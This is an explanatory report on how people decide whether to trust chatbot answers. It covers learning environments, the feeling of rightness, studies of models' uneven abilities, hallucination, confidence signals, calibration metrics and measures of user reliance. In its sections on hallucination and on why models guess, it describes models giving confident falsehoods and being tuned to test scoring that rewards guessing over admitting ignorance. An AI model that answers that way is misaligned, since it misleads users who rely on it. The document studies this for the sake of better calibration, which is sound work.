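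*Skill and Scepticism* (Greve, 2018) describes a way around this weakness. In the café wall illusion, parallel lines look tilted even to people who know the trick. Someone who suspects a trick can still give the right answer by comparing the lines one by one. Greve calls the ability to detect misleading appearances, and so avoid being taken in, *sceptical skill*. A chatbot user with this skill might find a wrong answer as convincing as anyone else does, but would recognise the kind of question on which convincing answers are often wrong.

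### Kind and wicked environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and his predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease from patient to patient with his hands.

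Robin Hogarth calls an environment *kind* if feedback is plentiful, accurate and clearly tied to the judgement it concerns, and *wicked* if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The 2015 paper explains the difference by comparing the setting where people learn something with the setting where they use it. An environment is kind when the two match, apart from random noise.

Suppose a manager hires people who score well on a test and watches how they perform, but never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. If the new recruits also get excellent mentors, their good performance will make the test look better than it is. If the local university lowers its standards without the manager noticing, lessons from earlier applicants may not apply to the next ones. More experience of the same kind may not correct these errors, because the cases the manager learns from differ systematically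 from the cases the manager must judge.

People tend to assume that the setting in which they learned matches the one in which they are judging. This is the simplest assumption, and even someone who knows that evidence is missing may not know how to adjust for it. But people can judge well when the evidence is good. Hogarth and Soyer let participants experience the outcomes of random processes one after another, on problems that people typically get wrong. The participants became quite accurate and were confident in their judgements.

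### Judging unfamiliar problems

Joshua Greene (2013) makes a related argument about moral judgement in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*. He compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Gut reactions, like the automatic settings, are efficient but inflexible, while conscious reasoning, like the manual mode, is slower but can handle new situations.

In a 2014 article with the same main title, Greene argued that automatic reactions work well only when trial and error has shaped them. That trial and error can be our ancestors', as with the fear of snakes; our culture's, as with the fear of guns in people who have never been harmed by one; or our own, as when a child touches a hot stove. Greene thought it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our instincts were reliable on moral problems where we had too little of any such experience, and he concluded that we should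 rely more on conscious reasoning for those problems.

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, a reply to Peter Railton's defence of intuition, Greene (2017) agreed that intuitions can come from sophisticated learning, but said that this learning needs representative examples and feedback that rewards the right things. For example, learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. He also distinguished how flexibly people learn an intuition from how flexible it is when they use it. A person can overrule a gut reaction but usually can't make it go away.

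The argument is hard to apply without a way to tell which problems are unfamiliar. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, discusses Greene's example of learning to drive. A new driver has already ridden in cars, played with toy ones and spent a lifetime judging distances. Almost every problem mixes the familiar and the unfamiliar in this way, and Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the distinction. The lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles* borrow a more practical rule from Hogarth, that people should trust an intuition when their past experience resembles the present case and came with plenty of valid feedback, and should otherwise be careful. These two conditions are less vague than familiarity, and people can often tell whether they are met.

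Chatbots are a mixed case of the sort Dale describes. People have long practice judging what other people tell them, but little with machines. Because an answer in ordinary language feels familiar, users could be more confident than their experience with models justifies.

### The feeling of rightness

Psychologists call the sense that a first answer is correct the *feeling of rightness*. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a 2021 paper on overconfidence, describes an experiment that Thompson and colleagues published in 2011. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind on each reasoning problem and immediately rated how sure they were of it. They were surer of the answers they had given faster.

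The usual explanation is that people treat ease as a sign of correctness. This is often sensible because, as the 2024 review *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* notes, people get through easy problems faster than hard ones. A quick answer is therefore often an answer to an easy problem. For example, most people who instantly name the capital of France are right.

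Thompson's result left open whether the feeling of rightness came from thinking of the answer quickly or from entering it quickly. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) varied how long it took to enter a response in two experiments, and found no evidence that this affected how right the answers felt or how much people reflected on them. The feeling therefore probably depends on how quickly the answer comes to mind.

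People don't always judge material differently when it is easier to process. In the 2019 study *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning*, participants processed some material more easily, but their judgements did not differ significantly. They may not have noticed the ease, or may have noticed it without letting it influence them.

The more strongly people feel that their first answer is right, the less they analyse it afterwards, according to the research reviewed in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (2026). This saves effort when the feeling is accurate, but it also makes people less likely to check a wrong answer that feels right.

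A well-known puzzle asks for the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat is $1 dearer. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective ones, although checking the answer takes only a few seconds. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* reports that people produce intuitive errors like this one faster than they reach correct answers by reasoning, so on such problems a fast answer is more likely to be wrong than a slow one.

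The feeling of rightness therefore predicts accuracy about as well as the ease of answering does. It helps with questions like those a person has practised but misleads on questions that suggest an easy wrong answer. Kahneman and Klein conclude more broadly that the correlation between confidence and accuracy is "not consistently high".

These experiments show that a sense of certainty can come from something other than the evidence for an answer. But they measured how people felt about answers they had thought of themselves, so they don't show that a chatbot's reply will feel right in the same way when it is easy to read.

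### Are a model's errors regular enough to learn?

Users can develop an intuition for when a model is right only if its errors follow a pattern they can recognise. Some patterns are easy to see, as when a model does well on general knowledge and badly on local services. Others may be too faint or too strange for people to notice.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer from one of a language model's answers about how it will do on another question. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 sets of test problems on subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

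For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change people's expectations about the second, but the changes that did occur were fairly predictable. A small language model trained on the survey responses could predict from the text of two questions whether people would revise their estimate. Given one pair that changed people's expectations and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. People seem to reason about models roughly as they reason about other people. Someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one too, but getting the easy one right is only weak evidence that they can answer the hard one.

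Language models did not always fit these expectations. In three cases, people who saw Llama 2, a model from Meta, answer one question correctly became more confident that it would get a second one right, but it got the second one wrong. It worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It correctly answered a question about who was playing in which position in a football match, but not a nearly identical one. It also correctly said what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to pick out which of two people had done something clearly wrong.

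A more capable model can lead to worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, asks it only arithmetic questions, and gets no wrong answers. The same user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem and decides that it can do all mathematics. If the user then asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

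The researchers tested eight real models for this problem. Their score rewarded people for expecting success on questions the model got right and for expecting failure on questions it got wrong:

*score* = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it would, and *α* is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. When both mistakes counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, at 0.569. When they raised *α* to 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest, 0.392.

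The gap between those last two scores is small, and the expectations behind them came from the predictive model rather than directly from people. The overall level of the scores is more informative. With *α* at 99, the score depends almost entirely on questions that the evaluated model got wrong, so scores just under 0.4 imply that people would have given each model, strong or weak, about a 60% chance of success on those questions. Someone who gave every question a 50% chance would have scored 0.5.

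A 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group showed how such misjudgements can lead to wrong answers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, calls the limit of AI's abilities "jagged" because a model may be able to do one task but not another that seems equally hard to people. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. The researchers also set a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because the spreadsheets looked complete but the interview notes contained a crucial detail. About 84% of consultants working without AI got it right, compared with about 70% of those using GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had also been briefly trained to use it.

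The researchers chose the business case to expose a weakness, so the experiment can't show how often consultants run into such tasks. But many of these skilled professionals, working in their own field, followed the model's output to a wrong answer without noticing. Both studies are out of date as measurements of what models can do, because today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and will make errors on different tasks.

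Even when errors follow a pattern, people may not use that pattern well if it is weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared the judgement of professionals, mostly in psychology and medicine, with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in eight, and the rest showed no difference. Formulas are better at detecting weak clues and apply them the same way every time. A user who has learned that a model often gets dates wrong may check them carefully at first but later forget.

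### Do users find out which answers were wrong?

Users often never learn whether an answer was right, and the answers they do check can mislead them about the rest. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 look odd to the user and 80 look normal. The user checks only the odd ones and finds eight errors. The normal-looking answers contain another eight errors, which the user never finds. Because every error the user found was in an odd-looking answer, the normal-looking ones seem safe to accept, even though one in ten is wrong.

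Users could correct this by checking some normal-looking answers at random. If they checked 20, they would find about two wrong. Few people have a reason to do this, since they trust an answer to avoid having to check it. Experimenters can tell participants after each question whether the AI was right, but people seldom get this feedback in everyday chatbot use.

Advice can also cause the outcome that seems to confirm it, as the physician's predictions did. For example, suppose a chatbot tells someone that a friend's short message sounds angry. If the person replies defensively and the friend takes offence, the chatbot will seem to have been right.

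### Does the lesson survive a change of model?

When a company replaces a model, its users are in the same position as the manager whose local university has lowered its standards. What they learned about the old model was accurate, but it may not apply to the new one, and they may not know that anything has changed.

Hogarth and colleagues point out that a changing environment can still be kind if people can work out how it changes, as they do with the seasons. Model updates are harder to work out. Users can reasonably expect a new model to be better overall, but they can't infer from this which old weaknesses remain. Improvement can even make users overconfident, as the calculus example shows.

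Experience can also mislead people when it is out of date. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once gave them a bad result and so never discover that it would now give a good one. A user who stopped asking a model about tax after one bad answer in 2024 will not find out whether a newer model gets it right. A user whose early answers were good keeps asking and has more chances to notice mistakes, so users correct unwarranted distrust more slowly than unwarranted trust.

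Vafa and colleagues expected that people's assumptions might change as they understood language models better, and recommended collecting new judgements over time. Their participants saw only one answer before each revised estimate, and the consultants worked on their tasks for only a few hours, so neither study can show whether months of regular use make people better at predicting where a model will fail.

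The conditions for skilled intuition suggest that people can judge a model's quick answers better in some kinds of work than in others. A programmer who uses one model every day and runs all the code it writes gets quick, clear feedback on similar tasks, and could plausibly develop a feel for which code will run. That feel may not extend to security flaws, because insecure code can run without errors for years before anyone exploits it.

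## How reliable are fast answers, and can the model itself tell?

Users who rarely find out which answers were wrong depend on the model's accuracy and on any warning it gives when it might be wrong. Both can change with how much the model reasons. Most ChatGPT replies seem to involve little reasoning. OpenAI says it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these cover the vast majority of use (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026).

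### Where reasoning improves accuracy

Reasoning can help a lot when a problem takes several steps. Anthropic tested its Claude Fable 5 models at several effort levels on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of difficult programming tasks. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), the score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5% to 6% at every level, so most of these tasks were too hard for it even with more reasoning.

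Some questions that look easy also take several steps to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without reasoning, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted 1. Models read text in chunks such as "SEE", not in single letters, so it is hard for them to count letters without spelling the word out first.

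Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that reasoning helps models recall even simple facts, which seem to need no intermediate steps. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing detail and checked whether it could supply the rest. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions, two in each direction. One might ask where the band Oasis played its first show, and its reverse might ask which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. A model passed only if it got each of the four right more than half the time.

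The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Someone who asks a single question would probably see fewer errors, because missing any one of the four questions about a fact counted as failing to recall it.

Reasoning improved recall most for obscure facts. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% from the least-viewed fifth. Reasoning added about 11 percentage points for the popular pages and 20 for the obscure ones. A fast answer about a little-known village therefore deserves more suspicion than one about Paris, even if the model was trained on text about both.

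*Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations for why reasoning helps a model recall facts that don't need to be worked out. Writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text says. The model may also write down related facts that lead it to the right one, but if it invents any of them, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

Reasoning helps much less with facts that a model never stored. In the experiment by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning let the models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

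Extra effort also adds little to factual recall once a model is already reasoning a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an independent test of specialist knowledge, measured Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy at 77% on high effort, 78% on extra high and 79% on the maximum. On an earlier version, which deducts points for wrong answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 points on high effort and 43 on extra high. These comparisons start from high effort, so they don't show how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing an instant answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small effect from telling models that already reason to "think step-by-step". The instruction added about one percentage point on general knowledge questions for one of the models and nothing on mathematics.

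Fast answers are also becoming more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with especially large gains at very low reasoning settings. The test used conversations in which users had caught older models making mistakes, which may favour the newer model. But an earlier comparison also included more typical factual questions, and on those OpenAI found that Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna, the model for free users, improved by only about 30% on the typical questions, half as much as on medical, legal and financial ones.

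### How often a model declines to answer

A model that doesn't know something can say so or guess. Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood a *hallucination*. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test that Artificial Analysis still runs in a revised form. The original had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It produces three figures that are easy to confuse:

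- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right. The others are partial answers and refusals.
- The *net score* rewards right answers and deducts for wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. It is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The gap between the two implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 57%. About 87% of its definite answers were right.

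Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A model with that rate that got only 60% of the questions right would answer 1.6% of all the questions wrongly, so more than 97% of its definite answers would be right. It would be less useful than Fable 5.2 to someone who wants as many answers as possible, but much safer for someone who accepts whatever it says. A model can also get a low hallucination rate by refusing nearly every question, which may be why some very small models do well on this measure.

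Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Reasoning doesn't reliably make models more willing to decline, either. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asked models questions that couldn't be answered from the videos they were shown, and compared three pairs of models that differed in how much they reasoned. More reasoning improved the ability to decline by 4 to 13 percentage points in one pair, barely changed it in another, and reduced it in the third. When the models did answer, they nearly always described something that wasn't in the video.

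### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, their theory predicts that after this stage the model will give the wrong date for at least 20% of birthdays.

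Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine worked this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for declining. Models tuned to score well on such tests will therefore guess rather than admit ignorance.

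They suggest telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it does better to decline. One that is 95% sure would gain half a point. The journal *Nature* published a version of the argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

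The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from tests. Human preferences could also cause it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the model learns to give them. Training can reduce guessing whatever its cause. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, and Gemini 4's results suggest that this works in practice. But a model can decline in the right cases only if something distinguishes its doubtful answers from its sound ones.

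### Four signals about a single answer

**Word probabilities.** A model writes its answer in small chunks of text. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every chunk that could come next. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.07. Multiplying the probabilities of all the chunks in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A low result can mean that the probability is spread across different answers, or across many wordings of the same answer.

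**Stated confidence.** A model can write that it is "fairly sure" or "90% sure". It produces these words the same way as the rest of the reply, so training that rewards confident prose can affect them too.

**Agreement across samples.** Models usually pick each chunk of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers ask it several times and count how often the most common answer appears. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates in three attempts, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. Disagreement like this is good evidence that the model is guessing, but agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, because the model can make the same mistake each time.

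As a model produces an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for thousands of answers they have already marked right or wrong, then train a small program, called a probe, to predict from a new answer's activations whether that answer is right. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that activations carry information about accuracy, but a probe that works on one kind of question may fail on another.

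Ordinary users normally see only the confidence stated in an answer, because chat apps don't usually display word probabilities or probe readings. They can check whether the model gives the same answer again by repeating the question, preferably in a new chat, where it can't simply copy its earlier reply. Few people will do this for everyday questions, since it takes much of the time a fast answer saves.

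### How to score a model's confidence

Researchers use three common measures to compare a model's confidence with its results.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups, such as 80% to 90%. In each group they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

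*ECE* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*accuracy*ₖ − *confidence*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, and *N* is the total. An ECE of zero means confidence matches accuracy in every group.

The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score alone doesn't show which of them is poor.

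The *area under the ROC curve* measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A is 84% confident in 50 answers, of which 42 are right, and 76% confident in the other 50, of which 38 are right. Model B is 95% confident in 70 answers, all of which are right, and 85% confident in the other 30, of which 10 are right.

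| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.158 | 0.149 |
| Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.94 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A user who checks its 50 lower-confidence answers will find 12 of its 20 errors, only two more than they would expect from checking 50 at random. Model B is badly overconfident, yet a user who checks its 30 lower-confidence answers will find every error. The user first has to learn that an answer from this model with 85% confidence is probably wrong. Researchers can often correct that kind of overconfidence by rescaling the scores, but rescaling can't make Model A's scores any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

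### Does reasoning make a model's confidence more accurate?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models "mostly" know what they know. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises their work as showing that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But chatbot users seldom give the model a list of possible answers, and companies have since added a lot of training that can change how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy.

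Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. The first stage pushes a model towards calibration by penalising it for assigning too much or too little probability to what comes next, but reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily do this.

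More recent results suggest that reasoning improves some confidence signals and worsens others. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. With reasoning, the probabilities the models gave their answers became less well calibrated in most of the tests. For one model solving mathematics problems with pictures, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Agreement across samples, however, became better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. One likely reason is that once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, that answer is the obvious thing to write next, so its probability is high even if the reasoning was wrong. Drawing several samples repeats the whole process, so the reasoning can differ each time.

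Calibration can improve and still be poor. For a small Gemma model answering general questions about pictures, reasoning reduced the ECE of agreement from 0.450 to 0.352, which leaves an average gap of 35 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on forecasting events from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. Forecasts given with at least 90% confidence were wrong 20% to 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting was worse calibrated than simpler models. The paper suggests that a long chain of reasoning may add arguments for the model's first guess. That is plausible, but the simpler models also differed from GPT-5.2 in other ways, so the comparison can't show that longer reasoning was the cause. *Calibration Drift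 Under Reasoning* (2026) found that longer reasoning could raise confidence faster than accuracy in small models on questions designed to trick them, but notes that this may not hold in general.

Users who read a model's reasoning may look for signs of doubt. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to reason made them admit uncertainty more often. But these admissions often didn't predict whether the answer was right, and some appeared less often with right answers than with wrong ones. Confidence that fitted the evidence was one of the best signs of a correct answer. Whether the reasoning includes "I'm not sure" is therefore a poor basis for accepting or rejecting an answer.

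### Who decides how much to reason?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a program called a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, the choice depended on the type of conversation, how complex the question was, whether the answer needed tools, and whether the user had asked for more thought, for example by writing "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. Only the last measures reliability directly. Users who prefer a wrong but pleasing fast answer could train the router to choose the fast model for questions that need reasoning.

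Newer systems often use a single model that adjusts how much it reasons, but the model must still judge whether a question needs reasoning. Calderon and colleagues point out that this requires it to recognise when it can't recall a fact directly. In their tests, the leading models needed reasoning to recall 10% to 20% of the facts. If a model wrongly treats a question about one of those facts as easy, it gives a fast answer that is probably wrong.

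*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give two separate confidence estimates. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the question. Afterwards, it estimates how likely its particular answer is to be right. The first estimate could help decide whether to reason, and a user needs the second to decide whether to accept the reply.

Whether the system answered fast or reasoned first is by itself a weak sign of reliability, because harder questions tend to get more reasoning. Suppose a model's fast answers are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones, and reasoning raises the second figure to 75%. If the system answers the easy questions fast and uses reasoning for the hard ones, 95% of the fast answers will be right but only 75% of the reasoned ones. A user who compared the two groups might conclude that reasoning makes the model less accurate,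 although it halved the errors on hard questions.

If the router misclassifies 20 of the hard questions as easy, about 94% of the fast answers will still be right. But half of the answers to those 20 questions will be wrong, and users won't be able to identify them from the mode. A user who chooses more effort for a particular question avoids this problem, because the question stays the same and only the amount of reasoning changes. The extra effort is likely to help with a hard programming task or an obscure fact, but not with a fact the model never learned.

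## How is calibrated reliance measured?

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what a user would have answered without the AI, because a user whose final answer matches the AI's might have given the same answer anyway. Most researchers ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's.

### The answer, the advice and the decision

In the standard design, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Psychologists had already used this sequence to study how people take advice from one another. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, applied it to detecting fake hotel reviews. They recruited 200 people online and gave each person 16 reviews. Participants judged whether each review was genuine or fake and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's verdict and could change both their answer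 and their rating. Half also saw which words had influenced the verdict most. Each correct decision earned 12 cents, and participants got no feedback during the main task.

The AI classified 86% of such reviews correctly, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was wrong about half of them. Otherwise each participant would have seen only two or three errors, too few to show how they handled them. The final scores therefore don't measure how well people would do with this AI on ordinary reviews.

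Other researchers show the AI's answer together with the question and record only the final answer. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for preferring this concurrent design. Outside the laboratory, people often consult an AI without first deciding for themselves. People who commit to an answer may also stick to it, so asking for one first can change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Both reasons apply to chatbots, whose users seldom write down a guess before asking a question.

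If participants don't give a first answer before seeing the AI's, researchers can still count how many of the AI's right and wrong answers they ended up giving, but can't observe whether they switched to those answers or held them all along. Schoeffer and colleagues describe how Tejeda and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a statistical model that infers people's reliance strategy without asking for a first answer. Tejeda and colleagues checked the model's predictions in experiments where people classified everyday pictures.

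### One user and 100 questions

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions in the standard design. The user gets 60 right at first, and the AI gets 80 right.

- On 50 questions both are right, and the user keeps the answer every time.
- On 30 questions only the AI is right. The user switches to its answer on 24 and stays wrong on 6.
- On 10 questions only the user is right. The user keeps the right answer on 3 and gives it up on 7.
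- On 10 questions both are wrong, and the user keeps the wrong answer every time.

The user finishes with 77 right answers, 17 more than before the advice and three fewer than the AI.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling them in the literature. The table also shows how many times each combination occurs in the example.

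| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Times | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
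| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

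The traditional way to measure reliance is to compare the user's final answer with the AI's, ignoring the answer the user gave before seeing the AI's. A user who ends up with the AI's wrong answer is counted as overrelying, even if they believed it from the start.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view, which counts only disagreement cases, where the user's first answer differs from the AI's. They argued that it matters ethically as well as scientifically whether the AI's advice led someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

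The dominance view comes from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who wanted to know how much a technology influences its users and whether that influence helps. Its labels can confuse readers who know the other two views, because it uses "overreliance" for any switch to the AI's answer, even when that answer is right. A user who drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one therefore shows "beneficial overreliance".

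### What each measure counts

The next table defines the common measures and applies them to the user in the example. It also shows a user with the same first answers who ignores the AI and one who always follows it. RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance.

| Measure | What it counts | Needs a first answer? | Ignores the AI | User in the example | Always follows the AI |
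|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Right final answers, out of all questions | No | 60% | 77% | 80% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all questions | No | 60% | 91% | 100% |
| Overreliance | Wrong AI answers the user ends up giving, out of all wrong AI answers | No | 50% | 85% (17/20) | 100% |
| Underreliance | Right AI answers the user ends up rejecting, out of all right AI answers | No | 37.5% | 7.5% (6/80) | 0% |
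| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, out of disagreement cases | Yes | 0% | 77.5% (31/40) | 100% |
| RAIR | Switches to the AI's answer, out of cases where only the AI was right | Yes | 0 | 0.8 (24/30) | 1 |
| RSR | Own answers kept, out of cases where only the user was right | Yes | 1 | 0.3 (3/10) | 0 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers, out of disagreement cases | Yes | 25% | 67.5% (27/40) | 75% |

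*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user follows the AI. With yes-or-no questions, this is the same as the switch fraction.

These measures suit questions with a few possible answers. When people estimate a number, researchers often use the *weight of advice*:

*weight of advice* = |*final estimate* − *first estimate*| / |*advice* − *first estimate*|

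Suppose a user guesses that a town has 20,000 inhabitants, a chatbot says 30,000, and the user settles on 25,000. The weight of advice is the user's shift divided by the gap between the first guess and the advice, which here is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 usually means the user adopted it completely. The formula measures how far the user moved but not whether the move made the estimate more accurate, so the weight would be 0.5 even if the first guess of 20,000 was correct.

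RAIR and RSR together determine the final accuracy, provided that the user never abandons an answer the AI agrees with:

*final accuracy* = *both right* + *RAIR* × *only the AI right* + *RSR* × *only the user right*

For the user in the example, this gives 50 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 77. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead estimates the size of each group from the overall accuracy of the person and the AI, assuming that their errors are independent, which gives 77.2%.

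The formula also shows that the same RAIR and RSR can lead to good or bad results. If the user were more accurate than the AI, with the AI alone right on 10 questions and the user alone right on 30, the same RAIR and RSR would give a final accuracy of 50 + 8 + 9 = 67%, down from the 80% the user would have scored without the advice.

### Does this user rely too much?

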